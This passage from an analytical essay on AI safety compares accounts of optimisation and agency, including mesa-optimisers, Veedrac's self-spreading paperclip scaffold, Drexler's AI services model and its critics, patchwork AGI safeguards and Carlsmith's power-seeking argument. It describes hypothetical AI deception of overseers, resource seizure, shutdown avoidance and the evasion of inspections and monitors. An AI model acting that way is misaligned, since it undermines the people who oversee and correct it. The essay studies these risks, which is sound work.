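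Duality matters for safety because an engineer who can find the part that steers a system can inspect it or switch it off. A purchasing department whose staff and software keep adjusting to each other may have no such part. If someone removed the software, the staff might already have learned to make the same choices.

A system is retargetable if a tiny change can give it a different target while leaving it just as robust. Flipping a sign in the robot's code could make it carry the ball to the highest point in the valley. Without the robot, sending the ball somewhere else would require reshaping the valley, and changing the shape of a tree's leaves would require editing the DNA in all its cells at once. High retargetability makes it easier for developers to correct a mistake, but also for a thief to redirect the system. High robustness with low retargetability is the most worrying combination,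 because people who dislike where such a system is heading can't easily stop it or give it a better target.

### Other definitions of optimisation

Flint's definition is about what happens during a process. An earlier measure by Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), looks only at the result. It requires a ranking of the possible outcomes from best to worst, and then asks how unlikely it is that a random choice would have done as well:

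optimisation power in bits = log₂(number of possible outcomes / number at least as good as the actual one)

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) gives the example of achieving the second-best of eight outcomes. Two of the eight are at least that good, so the optimisation score is log₂(8/2), or 2 bits. A purchasing system that chose the cheapest of 1,024 suppliers would score 10 bits.

It would also score 10 bits if it had picked a supplier at random and been lucky. Yudkowsky would reply that such luck is rare, so a high score is evidence of some optimisation. A reader pointed out that the strength of the evidence depends on what sort of optimiser one expects. If any optimiser in the area would have achieved at least 100 bits, a result of 10 bits is evidence that there isn't one. Flint's approach would be to raise the cheapest supplier's price and see whether the system switched to another.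 This is a better test, but it requires access to the system, whereas Yudkowsky's measure can apply to a single outcome after the fact.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) instead defines an optimiser as a system that carries out an internal search. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle because a designer searched for a suitable shape, but the cap does no searching, so it is not an optimiser. Many trained networks may not search either. However, a training algorithm could also produce a network that does its own searching, which Hubinger and colleagues call a mesa-optimiser, from the Greek for "below".

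A mesa-optimiser's objective may differ from the one its developers trained it on. Suppose training rewards a system for reaching the door of a maze, and all the doors are red. The system might learn to head for doors or for red things, and its behaviour in training would be the same either way. In a maze with blue doors and red objects, a system that had learned to head for red things would navigate skilfully to the wrong place. A system that had learned nothing useful for the new maze would be less worrying because it would only wander around.

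Abram Demski replied the same month in *Selection vs Control* that this definition covers only one of two kinds of optimisation. A selection process, such as an algorithm that tests thousands of designs on a computer, can try many options and get feedback on each, and only its final choice is judged. A control process gets only one attempt, and everything it does along the way counts. Demski's main example is a heat-seeking missile, which can't fly ten routes and keep the best. It may have a simple model of where its target is, but if it steers by a fixed formula, it does no search and so isn't an optimiser by Hubinger's definition.

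Selection and control often occur together. A chess program playing a real game is a control process, since it can't take back a move, but it chooses each move by a selection process that considers many. Demski noted that the best way we know to build a powerful controller is to put a search inside it. But Demski thought that systems start to seem like agents somewhere before that stage, and that a learned controller with no internal search might become severely misaligned, though not by planning to deceive anyone. Hubinger and colleagues allowed for something similar in a footnote. They were ultimately worried about optimisation towards a coherent but unsafe objective, and they said it was unclear whether search was necessary or sufficient for that.

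So the choice of definition affects what an analyst looks for. Someone who looks only for an internal search could miss a dangerous controller. Flint's definition would include it, because the definition depends on how a system responds to disturbances, not on the mechanism behind the response. It also correctly excludes the bottle cap, since water that has escaped from a bottle doesn't tend to go back in.

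### A recommender that changes its audience

A reviewer of *The ground of optimization* asked for an example of an AI system that optimises but is not an agent, and objected that Flint's example was a tree. The square-root program arguably fits, but nobody considers it dangerous. A recommender system, the software that selects which articles or products to show each user, is a more serious candidate when its owners keep retraining it on the behaviour of people it has already influenced.

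Suppose a news site measures its recommender by how accurately it predicts what readers will click. The score can rise because the predictions improve or because the readers become more predictable. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, named the second possibility auto-induced distributional shift, which is a change in an algorithm's inputs caused by its own behaviour. Such a shift can be good. For example, a collision alarm that works well changes its own data by making collisions rarer.

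They built a small simulation of a news site. At each step a reader arrived, the recommender put an article on one topic at the top, and the reader clicked on something. The recommender was a very simple network that learned only to predict clicks. Whenever a reader saw a topic at the top, readers of the same type became more interested in it. They also became more or less likely to visit the site, depending on how much the top article interested them. After a few hundred steps, the audience had usually shrunk to a single type of reader.

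No part of this loop planned to drive anyone away. But Krueger and colleagues stress that they built the shift into the simulation, so the result does not show how much real news sites change their readers. The outcome also depended on starting with a roughly equal mix of readers and on the audience changing faster than individual tastes. In Flint's terms, these conditions limit the basin of attraction. The natural test of Flint's definition would have been to bring the lost readers back and see whether they left again, but the experiment did not include this.

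Later simulations support parts of this picture. In a case study of a retrained recommender, *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes a distribution that persisted in later rounds, which suggests a locally stable equilibrium, a state the system returns to after small disturbances. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) models an online shop that periodically retrains its recommender on customers' purchases. Individual customers bought a wider range of products, but with most recommenders, total sales became concentrated on fewer items. Whether customers became more alike depended on the recommender. An analyst who looked only at one customer's purchases would miss the concentration.

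Krueger and colleagues were more interested in the effect of changing the training method. In population-based training, several copies of a model learn in parallel. At regular intervals, the algorithm replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best-performing fifth and slightly varies the training settings. With 20 copies of the recommender, this method produced accurate predictions sooner, but readers' interests and the make-up of the audience also changed faster. The extra shift appeared only in recommenders more than 60 per cent accurate. Below that level, the method caused less shift than ordinary training.

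A simpler experiment helps explain this. On each turn, a learner chooses whether to cooperate or defect against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers its score by half a point on the current turn but raises it by a full point on the next. A learner that always cooperates therefore averages 0 points per turn, while one that always defects averages −0.5. But the training rewards the learner only for the current turn, which should teach it to defect. With a basic training method, it nearly always learned to defect. With population-based training and a large population, it often learned to cooperate. Population-based training keeps the copies that score well, and a copy scores better if it has been cooperating, even though no copy ever learns to take future turns into account.

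Krueger and colleagues describe the incentive to cooperate as present throughout but hidden from the basic learner. Population-based training revealed it without any change to the reward. Cooperation can also emerge without an elaborate outer process. Q-learning, a standard form of reinforcement learning, led to cooperation 80 to 90 per cent of the time in three runs out of five, because the previous and current moves tended to be the same and this correlation skewed the algorithm's estimates. So developers can't conclude that a system will behave short-sightedly just because its objective is short-sighted.

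The proposed remedy was to rotate the learners through separate copies of the environment, so that any benefit from a learner's influence would go to the next learner. This greatly reduced the problem in the simple experiments but did not work on the simulated news site.

The reviewer who asked for an example defined agency as optimisation plus learning, because an agent can steer many different worlds towards its goal without knowing in advance which one it is in. The ordinary recommender falls short of this definition because it learns what people click on but not how to change them. Population-based training comes closer, since it favours whatever influence on readers happens to work. The same network on the same website could therefore be closer to agency or further from it, depending on how its owners retrain it.

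### Does optimisation make agents dangerous?

The recommender example suggests that optimisation can cause some harm without agency. In *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* (2022), the pseudonymous writer Veedrac made the much stronger claim that optimisation is the source of the danger from advanced AI and agents are only the means by which it does harm.

Veedrac argues through a story in which a developer has built a language model that is more insightful than any human but seems safe. It has no wants and no memory, and it can't think for longer than the equivalent of about ten seconds. The developer asks for the best way to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model suggests buying them online. The developer asks for a better way, and the model replies with a few lines of code. The script would prompt the model for a list of ideas, prompt it again for a program to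 carry out each idea, and run all the programs.

In Veedrac's main version, the developer reads the script and sensibly doesn't run it. Veedrac then imagines what might happen if the developer did. The script might crash or place some annoying orders. But one call to the model might return a warning that the programs are badly coordinated, with a suggestion to add a program that keeps track of the time. Another might return a new version of the original script that gives later calls better information. The programs spread across the developer's computers, and eventually one group starts keeping a shared database, becomes better organised than the rest and shuts the others down. All the improvement has happened in the code around the model, which is no more intelligent than it was at the start.

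The story doesn't require the model to have a secret goal. The model offers the script because its training made it good at finding effective answers, and a program that keeps trying things is an effective answer to a request for more paperclips. If the developer forbids the model from calling itself, it can recommend calling a different model. If the developer wants only advice about running a factory, the advice might include self-replicating machines that could destroy the world if someone gave them the wrong instructions. Veedrac sees the danger in being very good at general tasks, because that makes dangerous things achievable.

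The story is a good warning about safety checks. An inspector could correctly conclude that the model had no goals and still be wrong to call it safe, because a few lines of ordinary code would turn it into an agent, and the inspector can't assume that no one will run them. One reader responded to the essay with a link to a tool that let people operate a computer's command line through GPT-3, an early language model. Companies now sell models with this kind of loop already attached.

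The story is less successful as an argument that agents don't matter much. No one gets hurt in the version where the script isn't run. The script has a stated goal and a routine for pursuing it, which Veedrac acknowledges makes it an agent. Veedrac even says that all models will end up killing people by means of agents, because few other things could do it so reliably. So the story is mostly an argument about where dangerous agents come from. It is a reason to examine systems that are not yet agents, but an agent still causes the feared outcome. The self-replicating machines come closest to an exception, but even there someone has to send the wrong instructions.

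Another participant questioned whether strong optimisation is dangerous in itself, and gave the example of measuring a piece of wood to the nearest atom. The equipment could be dangerous, but the result would only be a number on paper. Veedrac answered that the measurement is safe because it leaves so little room for different solutions, whereas a baseball optimised without limit for speed would end the world. This is a substantial concession, because if danger depends on the range of solutions available, a strong optimiser with a narrow enough task may be safe, and the amount of optimisation alone is a poor guide to the risk.

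### Can optimisation and agency come apart?

One reader summarised the essay as saying that "agency is orthogonal to optimization power", meaning that either can vary without the other, and Veedrac called this a reasonable takeaway. A critic in the comments replied that the claim was clearly false on any reasonable definition of the two terms. The critic argued that a system has to keep thinking while it carries out a plan, so it is misleading to imagine a clever planner that finishes its work and hands the plan to a simple agent. Veedrac answered that the model in the story produced each action when asked, rather than planning everything in advance. On this view, being able to think of a good next action is different from being an agent that takes it.

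Some arithmetic supports the critic. Suppose a plan has ten steps, and each works nine times out of ten, independently of the rest. A system that carries out the plan without checking will complete all ten steps only about 35 per cent of the time. If it notices each failure and retries that step once, it will succeed about 90 per cent of the time. The planner is no better than before, but the ability to notice and retry has made the whole system more robust, in Flint's terms.

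But Veedrac is right that agency and optimisation power can sit in different components, such as a clever model and the short, simple loop that keeps calling it. The two can still reinforce each other, so an analyst who tests the model without the loop will see most of the intelligence but may greatly underestimate what the combination can do.

Agency also affects how many things a system can optimise. *Agents are dangerous*, a page on the theory of agents, argues that optimisation can be dangerous and that agents are more likely to be dangerous. An agent with a general-purpose search can direct it at anything in its model of the world, whereas the recommender's loop can change only what its readers see and whether they come back. This is a good reason to consider agents the more dangerous part of the class, though it doesn't make the rest harmless.

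### Is the class too wide or too narrow?

Flint's definition is broad. In mathematics, an attractor is a set of states that a system approaches and stays near. Flint accepts that target sets are essentially attractors, so the ball in the valley counts as an optimising system. The reviewer complained that a study of "optimization risks" would have to include pandemics and runaway global warming, which need quite different solutions from those for AI. *Defining optimization*, from Dovetail, a research group that works on the theory of agents, treats attractors as optimisers and reserves the name "agents" for a more interesting class of them.

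Restricting the class to AI systems removes bacteria and the climate but leaves plenty of harmless programs. Yudkowsky's 2008 essay offers a way to exclude some of these. It treats the label "optimiser" as useful when we can't predict a system's steps in detail but can predict where it will end up. If a coin always lands on heads, saying that it wants to adds nothing. The ball and the square-root program hardly need the label either, since anyone can work out their next step. An analyst could then set aside systems whose target states don't involve anything people care about. A recommender that kept returning to the same narrow audience however its editors rearranged the front page would meet both criteria.

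Another objection is that the observer chooses the target. An observer could call any system's outcome its target and conclude that the system had optimised perfectly. *Defining optimization* compares this to the point that some utility function fits any series of choices, and does not regard it as a serious threat. A 2023 draft, *introduction to optimization*, likewise calls the problem important but solved. Flint's definition makes this harder to do. If someone moves a billiard ball and the balls come to rest in a new arrangement, the observer was wrong to name the first arrangement as the target.

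The observer also decides which states to count as possible, and this choice affects the measurement. Suppose a thermostat keeps a room between 19 and 21 degrees. If the room could otherwise have been anywhere from −10 to 40 degrees, with all temperatures equally likely, the thermostat achieves about 4.6 bits on Yudkowsky's measure. If the building's insulation would have kept the room between 18 and 22 degrees anyway, the thermostat achieves only 1 bit. Both figures are correct given their assumptions, so anyone who reports that an AI system is a strong optimiser should say what they think would have happened without it. This may be very hard to know for a recommender that has already shaped its audience for years.

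The class of optimising systems may also be too narrow. A network that produced the recipe for a new poison in one pass would fall outside it for the same reason as Flint's face recogniser, but the recipe would be just as dangerous. The definition has little to do with the quality of an answer. A program that looks up the square root of two in a table gives the same result as Flint's program but is not an optimising system.

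Veedrac's model answers a question and stops, so it also falls outside Flint's class until someone runs the script. Veedrac fears optimality, meaning how close something comes to the best possible answer, and a nuclear weapon can have a lot of it without steering anything. Anyone who accepts this argument therefore has no reason to limit safety analysis to optimising systems. A service that gives one answer and shuts down can also be dangerous if the answer is good enough and the person who asked for it uses it.

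## What does it mean to see advanced AI as a collection of services?

In Eric Drexler's model of advanced AI, Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS), general ability belongs to a growing collection of services, and no single service has to be generally intelligent. The basic unit is close to a program that answers one question and shuts down. The collection can build a new service for a task it can't yet perform. Drexler proposed this as a different route to the abilities of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a single system able to do almost any intellectual task that people can. Writers on superintelligence had mostly imagined AGI as an agent that keeps redesigning itself.

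### How the model works

Each service has a bounded task. One of Drexler's main examples is a translation system, which takes in one text and returns another. It may need to know a lot of history, chemistry and psychology to translate well, but the task gives it no reason to use that knowledge for anything else. *Book Review*, a Slate Star Codex essay about Drexler's report, describes a hypothetical version of Google Translate that handles multilingual puns in hundreds of languages and is still just a translation app.

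Drexler argues that optimising such a system harder will make it narrower, just as a car built for racing can't carry a busload of passengers. If developers penalise computation, a translation system that uses some of it to make plans will lose out to one that doesn't. This argument holds only if the objective is limited in time and scope and penalises resource use and side effects. The objective in Veedrac's example, a baseball optimised without limit for speed, meets neither condition.

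The model also separates the development of a system from its use. People learn a job largely by doing it, but the machine that does a job need not be the one that learns it. In Drexler's example of self-driving cars, if 1,000 cars each drive for ten hours a day, their manufacturer collects 10,000 hours of experience daily, which would take one car almost three years. The manufacturer uses the records to train a new version, tests it and sends it to every car. The cars can stay unchanged between updates, and none of them has to contain the systems used to build AI.

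In this view, AI improves through automated research. Drexler reasoned that if AI can gradually take over human tasks, it can take over the tasks of AI research. In 2019 researchers already had programs that searched for better network designs and training algorithms, though people still had to define what the programs searched through. Drexler expected people to move from technical work to describing what they wanted and judging the results. Progress could become very fast without any system rewriting itself, because each improved tool would help to build others. He thought this basic research would need little supervision, since a better algorithm has no effect until someone uses it. That assumes the research systems have no other way to affect the world.

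In this model, agents are among the products that services can supply. A self-driving car, for example, is an agent, but it can have a fixed design and a limited job. Drexler saw no good reason to build a general, self-modifying agent, because services could do everything such an agent was supposed to be useful for. He still expected somebody to build one "unless actively prevented", since many people want to and advanced services would make it easier.

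### Designing a footbridge

Drexler examined engineering design in detail because it looks like a dangerous job for AI. A good design system has to understand the physical world, make plans and discuss them with people, the same abilities that worried Bostrom in question-answering machines.

Suppose a town wants a footbridge. A conversational service talks to the council, looks at the council's sketches and turns its wishes into a rough concept. Another service turns the concept into a technical specification, with limits on cost and load, and goes back to the council if a limit is unclear. A design service generates possible bridges, simulates each one and scores it against the specification, including requirements that nobody thought to state. It can reuse parts of earlier designs from a shared library. Other services look for faults in the best designs and compare them with rival proposals.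 The council chooses one, or changes its mind about what it wants and starts again. After the bridge opens, records of how it performs help improve the design services.

Human engineers already divide the work of designing a bridge in much this way. Drexler points out that a single AGI would have to carry out the same steps internally, where people would find them harder to inspect. None of the services is tasked with improving itself or bringing about a preferred state of the world. Drexler also doesn't regard the council's involvement as a delay, because finding out what the council wants is part of designing the bridge.

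This division of labour doesn't stop the system from manipulating the council unless developers also score its proposals in the right way. Suppose design A would be worth 10 to the town and design B would be worth 8. If the system describes both honestly, the council has a 50 per cent chance of accepting A and a 90 per cent chance of accepting B. A developer might score each proposal by the results it is likely to produce:

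score = P(accepted) × value if accepted

A then scores 5 and B scores 7.2. If the system hid A's maintenance costs and so raised its chance of acceptance to 95 per cent, A would score 9.5, so this rule rewards deception. Drexler's alternative is to score each option only by its value if accepted. A then scores 10 however the system describes it, so the system gains nothing by hiding the costs. Grace makes the same point by distinguishing between searching for plans and searching for sentences, but Drexler's version is a rule that a developer could apply.

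The rule removes that incentive only if someone chooses to use it. Drexler warns that developers who compete for customers may end up rewarding whichever system produces the most appealing proposals. The example is also an easy case for human choice, because a council that approves one bridge a year has time to question the design. A company that approves 500 software changes a day can't give each one that much attention.

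### Does a collection of services have a goal?

Drexler sees an "extraordinarily weak" case for the claim that a large enough collection of capable services amounts to one big agent. He grants that each service may count as an expected-utility maximiser, since a service that acts only once or values all outcomes equally easily meets the definition. But it doesn't follow that the collection is also an expected-utility maximiser.

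Under majority voting, services that each have consistent preferences can form a group that doesn't. Suppose three purchasing services vote on three suppliers. The service that judges cost ranks them Ash, Birch, Cedar. The one that judges speed ranks them Birch, Cedar, Ash, and the one that judges reliability ranks them Cedar, Ash, Birch. Ash then beats Birch, Birch beats Cedar, and Cedar beats Ash, each by two votes to one. The department as a whole has the same circular preferences as the agent with the fruit, and no utility function fits them.

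Drexler's own argument relies more on structure. Services can have opposing jobs, as when one proposes plans and another looks for faults in them. A service that always gives the same output for the same input can't bargain with the others or adjust its behaviour to suit them. A client can also use one service to evaluate another, an option that anyone who models the collection as a single agent ignores.

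This shows that a collection need not have a goal of its own, but not how often collections will have one. A department whose choices formed a cycle would lose money, and its owner would soon add a rule to break it. The pressure towards coherence that Grace described therefore acts on collections as well as single systems. Another participant in the debate noted that developers might train connected services jointly, by passing error signals back from each service to the ones that supply it. Services trained together to improve one overall score look much more like a single optimiser than a group of rivals.

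### What could still go wrong

Drexler thought that AI provided as services could still be dangerous. Advanced services would help criminals and hostile governments as readily as anyone else. They could disrupt jobs, privacy and military security even if no one meant harm, and both winners and losers might have legitimate interests. Some services would harm users who welcomed them, as addictive games already do. Drexler thought this might raise intractable questions, because a remedy would have to override what people say they want.

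Drexler also thought services could lead to agents. Someone could use them to design a self-modifying AGI, or to build an adaptive system with the open-ended goal of making money. Connected services might also develop agent-like behaviour that nobody had planned. He saw no sharp line between agents and other systems, and his broader focus included continued research on agents so that designers could recognise which combinations to avoid.

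### Ngo's dilemma

Richard Ngo wrote *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019) after several conversations with Drexler. Ngo agreed that services would probably replace people in most intellectually demanding jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman AGI. But he thought powerful services would be hard to make safe individually, and weak ones would be hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

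Ngo used his own essay to show why combining weak services is hard. While writing it, he had to keep a general impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, revise it as he went and draw on a wide range of background knowledge. He could not see how one service would understand the ideas and pass the result to another that wrote the essay. He accepted that a powerful AI might well have separate parts, but he claimed that parts whose roles people can specify and understand will perform worse than parts that take whatever form training gives them. If a "service" can be any useful computation, then each lobe of the human brain is a service, and the model no longer gives any reassurance.

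A collection also needs something to coordinate it. Ngo imagined an overseer service that assigns the other services to projects as they come up. It would need broad knowledge of the world and might have to follow a plan for months. If the overseer had a goal of its own, it could use all the other services to pursue that goal.

Rohin Shah, who had written a summary of Drexler's report, shared some of these doubts. He thought that with enough data and computing power, one integrated system would beat a set of separate services at any particular task. Drexler answered that most fields have few direct links, as with ancient Greek and organic chemistry, so a component that many tasks can reuse will usually be easier to train and more robust. Two years later Shah offered a version of his view that accommodates both positions. He suggested that at any given time, people will use structured combinations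 of systems for the hardest tasks that AI can do, and that single models will then take over those tasks while people build new combinations for harder ones.

Shah defended Drexler more firmly on time, arguing that a service can maximise expected utility and still care only about what happens before a deadline. Drexler made a similar point against instrumental convergence, the claim that very different goals give reasons for the same intermediate steps, such as gaining resources. Ngo asked whether such a service would seize extra resources if they would help it do its task better. It would have to if it was maximising its utility, but then it didn't sound safe. Shah answered that it would, but he hoped it would have no way to seize a lot of resources and use them before the deadline.

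This answer means that the deadline offers less protection as systems get faster. A service with an hour to plan tomorrow's deliveries gains nothing from a scheme that takes a month, but it might gain a great deal from taking over another department's computers if that takes ten seconds.

They also disagreed about how much choice people would keep. Drexler expected AI to make quick tactical decisions in missile defence and financial trading, but he thought leaders would keep the strategic ones. He argued that an AI that can make excellent decisions can instead offer people a list of excellent options. Ngo replied that a chief executive who couldn't improve on the AI's advice or its execution would be an unnecessary expense. The company might then hand over control with an instruction such as "maximise shareholder value", which Drexler agreed would be dangerous. Shah compared the executive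 to a driver who follows Google Maps but checks that it hasn't chosen a closed road. The AI would do most of the thinking, so the check would take little time. Ngo said this made the AI the chief executive and the humans the board of directors. Shah replied that people have significant control over chief executives. Boards have that control partly because directors can understand the accounts and hire a replacement, and a board that couldn't follow its AI's reasoning would be less able to judge its decisions.

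Ngo concluded, with less confidence than he had in his other claims, that researchers should concentrate on agents unless risks from services were much easier to reduce. He expected people to build unified agents eventually, and thought these were more likely than services to cause a catastrophe. For example, cutting a 50 per cent risk by a tenth removes 5 percentage points, while cutting a 5 per cent risk by nine-tenths removes only 4.5. Shah replied that one person was then working on CAIS, compared with tens or hundreds working on agents. Someone could therefore favour more work on services without thinking them more dangerous than agents. If services came first, people might also be able to use them to control the agents that followed.

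### Which services would come first?

Wei Dai, another writer on AI safety, objected that "service" was a much vaguer idea than "agent". It covers everything from image classifiers to strategic planners and AI researchers, and the more advanced examples are hard to distinguish from AGI. Dai thought AGI was fairly well defined by comparison, as something close to an expected-utility maximiser. Shah repeated his point that any possible behaviour fits some utility function, and Dai admitted to oversimplifying. But the objection to "service" still holds, because the word describes only what a system does for a customer.

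Dai also argued that the safety of a world of services depends on the order in which they arrive. A narrow system that solves technical problems may be enough to create a dangerous technology. Judging whether people should use the technology seems to need broad reasoning, which may take longer to develop. Shah suggested building services to assess how disruptive an invention would be or what its developers might have overlooked. Dai asked how anyone would build them, since there are few past cases to learn from and those may be a poor guide to new technologies. A general reasoner might manage without past cases, but by the time one existed, AI would already have produced many of the inventions it was supposed to assess. Shah said he had no detailed answer.

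Ngo's essay originally ended by recommending work to make bounded, modular systems more competitive and Drexler's future more likely. After reading Dai's objection, he withdrew this recommendation, saying he had not analysed it enough. The revised ending recommends only studying how such systems might be safer or more dangerous than the alternatives. He still thought CAIS was more useful as a research agenda than as a forecast.

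Dai raised a related problem with Drexler's hope that people could use advanced services to build strong defences before any dangerous agent appeared. He argued that someone could connect a service that makes plans to one that carries them out, give both access to the internet, and have an agent almost at once. Shah first replied that both services would be bounded, so the combination would have no reason to gather resources or deceive anyone. Dai pointed out that a bounded service asked for a plan to cure cancer could still return one that involved deceiving people or even killing everyone. Shah conceded this but suggested that the dangerous steps would be in the plan, where people could look for them before acting on it. Dai had already raised the possibility that a developer in a hurry might remove this review.

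This exchange is still relevant, because users of many deployed agents can choose whether anyone reads the plan before the scaffold carries it out.

### Drexler's model after language models

Drexler's report appeared a month before OpenAI's first paper on GPT-2, an early large language model. More than four years later, *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* still accepted much of the report but criticised it for neglecting foundation models, which are large models that developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many uses. The report gave the impression that developers would train a separate model from scratch for each task in the economy, though the critique acknowledged that Drexler might not have meant this.

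Reviewing his own report in 2023, Drexler conceded that he had imagined specialised systems providing specialised services, whereas a single language model could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. He concluded that general ability makes specialisation easier, because developers can adapt one model to a narrow role with a prompt or some extra training. He had also argued in 2019 that an AGI would be more complicated to build than a set of services. He wrote that language models had undercut this argument significantly but not decisively.

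Some of his other revisions were more pessimistic. General agents now seemed easier to build than he had thought, and people seemed likely to develop them even though services had reduced their value. He thought a language model has no goals of its own but can play characters who do, including the worst characters in fiction. He called this update "far from reassuring". He still expected irresponsible or malicious people to be the main threat. He also stressed that he had meant to add to the study of agents, not replace it.

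Since then, Drexler has developed the model in a series of online essays, *AI Prospects*. In *Orchestrating Intelligence* (2025), he described systems in which one model directs others, so that even being a generalist becomes a specialised role. *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, which combines 27 of the essays, opens with the claim that "Intelligence is a resource, not an entity". It states that systems with several components have become dominant, and that most "agentic" products organise work on particular tasks without autonomously pursuing goals.

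In the essay, Drexler proposes that people organise powerful AI the way they organise large projects such as a flight to the Moon. Several models compete to propose plans and criticise each other's. People choose among the plans with advice from other models. Specialised systems then carry out parts of the chosen plan, each with a fixed budget and limited authority, while monitors look for problems. Drexler argues that the results can be trustworthy even if no single component is, because a dishonest component would have to win the cooperation of rivals whose job is to expose it. He grants that deception, misuse and systems that exploit flaws in their instructions are real risks, but he regards them as engineering and governance problems that don't follow from high capability itself.

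A commenter on *How and why to read Drexler on AI*, a sympathetic guide to Drexler's work, disputed his claim that optimisation means using as few resources as possible. The commenter noted that many optimisation problems involve finding a maximum, as when a salesman tries to sell as many goods as possible. The objection is fair, because a service that has to deliver a fixed result at the lowest cost will economise, but one that has to sell as much as it can will use any budget it can get. The guide says that Drexler is mapping what people could build, and not quite predicting or prescribing what they will build. That makes his recent essays harder to refute than the 2019 report, but also less useful to an analyst deciding which systems to worry about.

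### General ability from limited agents

In *Distributional AGI Safety*, five researchers at Google DeepMind (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) argue that general intelligence may first appear in a network of agents, none of which has it alone. They call this the patchwork AGI hypothesis. Their picture is distributed, like Drexler's, and they cite his report as a precedent, but the systems that make up their network are agents.

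Tomašev and colleagues illustrate this with a financial report. Agent A divides up the job. Agent B searches for market news and company filings, agent C extracts figures such as revenue from the filings, and agent D writes and runs code to analyse the trends. Agent A then combines the results into a report that none of them could have produced alone. The example is already dated, because a single deployed agent that can search and run code can now do all of this. They also noted that most models could not complete software tasks that take a person more than about three hours, but that limit has since risen well beyond three hours.

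Their economic argument doesn't depend on such limits. Using the most capable model for every task is expensive, so companies will often choose a cheaper one that is good enough. This creates demand for many specialised agents and for software that sends each task to the right one. Shared protocols such as the Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent standardise how agents connect to tools and to one another, which makes it easier for agents to find and use each other's skills.

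A patchwork could form without anyone deciding to build it, whereas Drexler's services come from organised development. Tomašev and colleagues think it might emerge gradually, or suddenly when someone introduces better software for dividing up tasks. People could be part of it, performing narrow jobs for a network that set its own objectives. There might be no single product to test and no clear moment when the patchwork arrived. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for networks that regularly solve problems in many fields that none of their members could solve alone, and for groups of agents that keep working closely together.

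Their proposed safeguards resemble the regulation of a market. Agents would trade inside a controlled environment with monitored connections to the outside. Each would have a permanent identity tied to a legal owner, and would leave a deposit that it would lose if it caused harm. An agent that filled a shared database with text that was 95 per cent redundant would pay a high fee, because redundant text makes searches slower and less accurate for other agents. An agent that runs code could contact one that holds data only through a monitored gateway. Automatic circuit breakers would slow or stop trading if activity suddenly surged. Safety requirements for individual agents, human oversight and legal liability would provide further protection.

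Like Drexler, Tomašev and colleagues hope that the visible exchanges between systems will be easier to govern than the hidden reasoning inside one. But they admit that the market is valuable only if it can affect the outside world, and that every connection is a possible way out for the agents. The volume of decisions could overwhelm the people who are supposed to approve them, and agents with rigorous safety checks might cost more and lose customers. They also cite research in which pricing algorithms learned to keep prices high just by watching the market, without exchanging messages. This weakens Drexler's argument that collusion is fragile, because such algorithms have no agreement for a rival to expose. Nobody has yet shown that a market of capable agents would stay within the proposed design.

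### How well does the 2019 description fit today's systems?

Drexler was right that advanced AI products would often combine several components, and that developers would use AI to improve AI. By 2023, language models were producing training data and feedback for other models. His separation of development from use also holds for the model itself, whose weights normally stay fixed during use. It holds less well for the whole product, because a scaffold with a memory can record what worked and reuse it later. A deployed agent may therefore change a good deal between the developer's tests.

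The components turned out differently from what he expected, and this matters more for safety. In 2019 he expected a service to be limited partly by the abilities it lacked, since an efficient translator would be unable to plan a route. A company can now make all four services in its purchasing department from one general model with four different prompts. The service that drafts contracts then also knows how to write software and persuade people. Its prompt, its training, and the tools and permissions the company gives it keep it to its task. It is highly retargetable, in Flint's terms, because someone who can change the prompt may be able to give it a different purpose in a few seconds.

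Drexler also underestimated the demand for agents. Companies now sell them widely, and the stages he separated in the design of a bridge can run one after another without a person making decisions in between. Because the stages still exist, a company can put a human decision back wherever it wants one, but the technology doesn't require it. This part of Drexler's model is therefore now a recommendation rather than a description of how AI systems work.

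His safety argument also relies on components that check each other independently. Suppose one model makes a serious error in 10 per cent of its plans and a critic misses 10 per cent of those errors. Only 1 per cent of plans then go ahead with an undetected error. If the critic is a copy of the model and tends to miss the same errors it makes, the figure could be close to 10 per cent. Tomašev and colleagues count shared origins as an advantage for coordination, since copies of one model are less likely to work against each other. Drexler suggested in 2023 that developers could make copies differ enough through extra training and prompts. An analyst can test this for a particular product by planting errors in its plans and comparing how many the built-in critic and another developer's model each catch.

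## Why might goal-directed agents deserve most of the attention?

Most faults in tools stay the same until somebody finds them. If a forecasting service underestimates the demand for steel, its developer can correct the forecasts, and the service won't try to get around the correction. A goal-directed agent can. For example, a purchasing agent that may no longer cancel inspections can switch to inspectors who pass everything. People who favour focusing on goal-directed agents expect this difference to grow with capability, until some agents have both a reason to defeat the safeguards and the ability to do it.

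### The argument in six steps

Omohundro's 2008 paper and a 2012 paper by Bostrom supplied the core of the argument. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith set it out as a series of premises in the 2021 report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* and limited it to systems with three properties. The first is advanced capability, which means outperforming the best humans at tasks that bring a lot of power in today's world, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. The second is making and carrying out plans in pursuit of objectives, using models of the world. The third is strategic awareness, which means that those models represent fairly accurately what the system could achieve by gaining power over people. The argument doesn't cover a chess engine, which plans but has no strategic awareness and only one skill, which brings little power.

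For systems that meet all three conditions, the case for a narrow focus runs as follows:

1. Developers will be able to build such agents and will have strong incentives to do so.
2. For a wide range of goals, an agent would achieve more if it gained resources, avoided shutdown and kept its goals unchanged.
3. An agent that plans and understands its situation will therefore tend to seek these things, even if it has to get round safeguards.
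4. Developers can't be confident before deployment that they have removed this tendency.
5. If such an agent succeeds on a large enough scale, people will permanently lose control of their future.
6. Faulty tools and services don't work against correction in this way, so agents deserve most of the attention.

The first five steps condense Carlsmith's argument and the reasoning behind it. Doubts about the steps add up, so someone who gave each an 80 per cent chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones were, would give all five together only about a 33 per cent chance.

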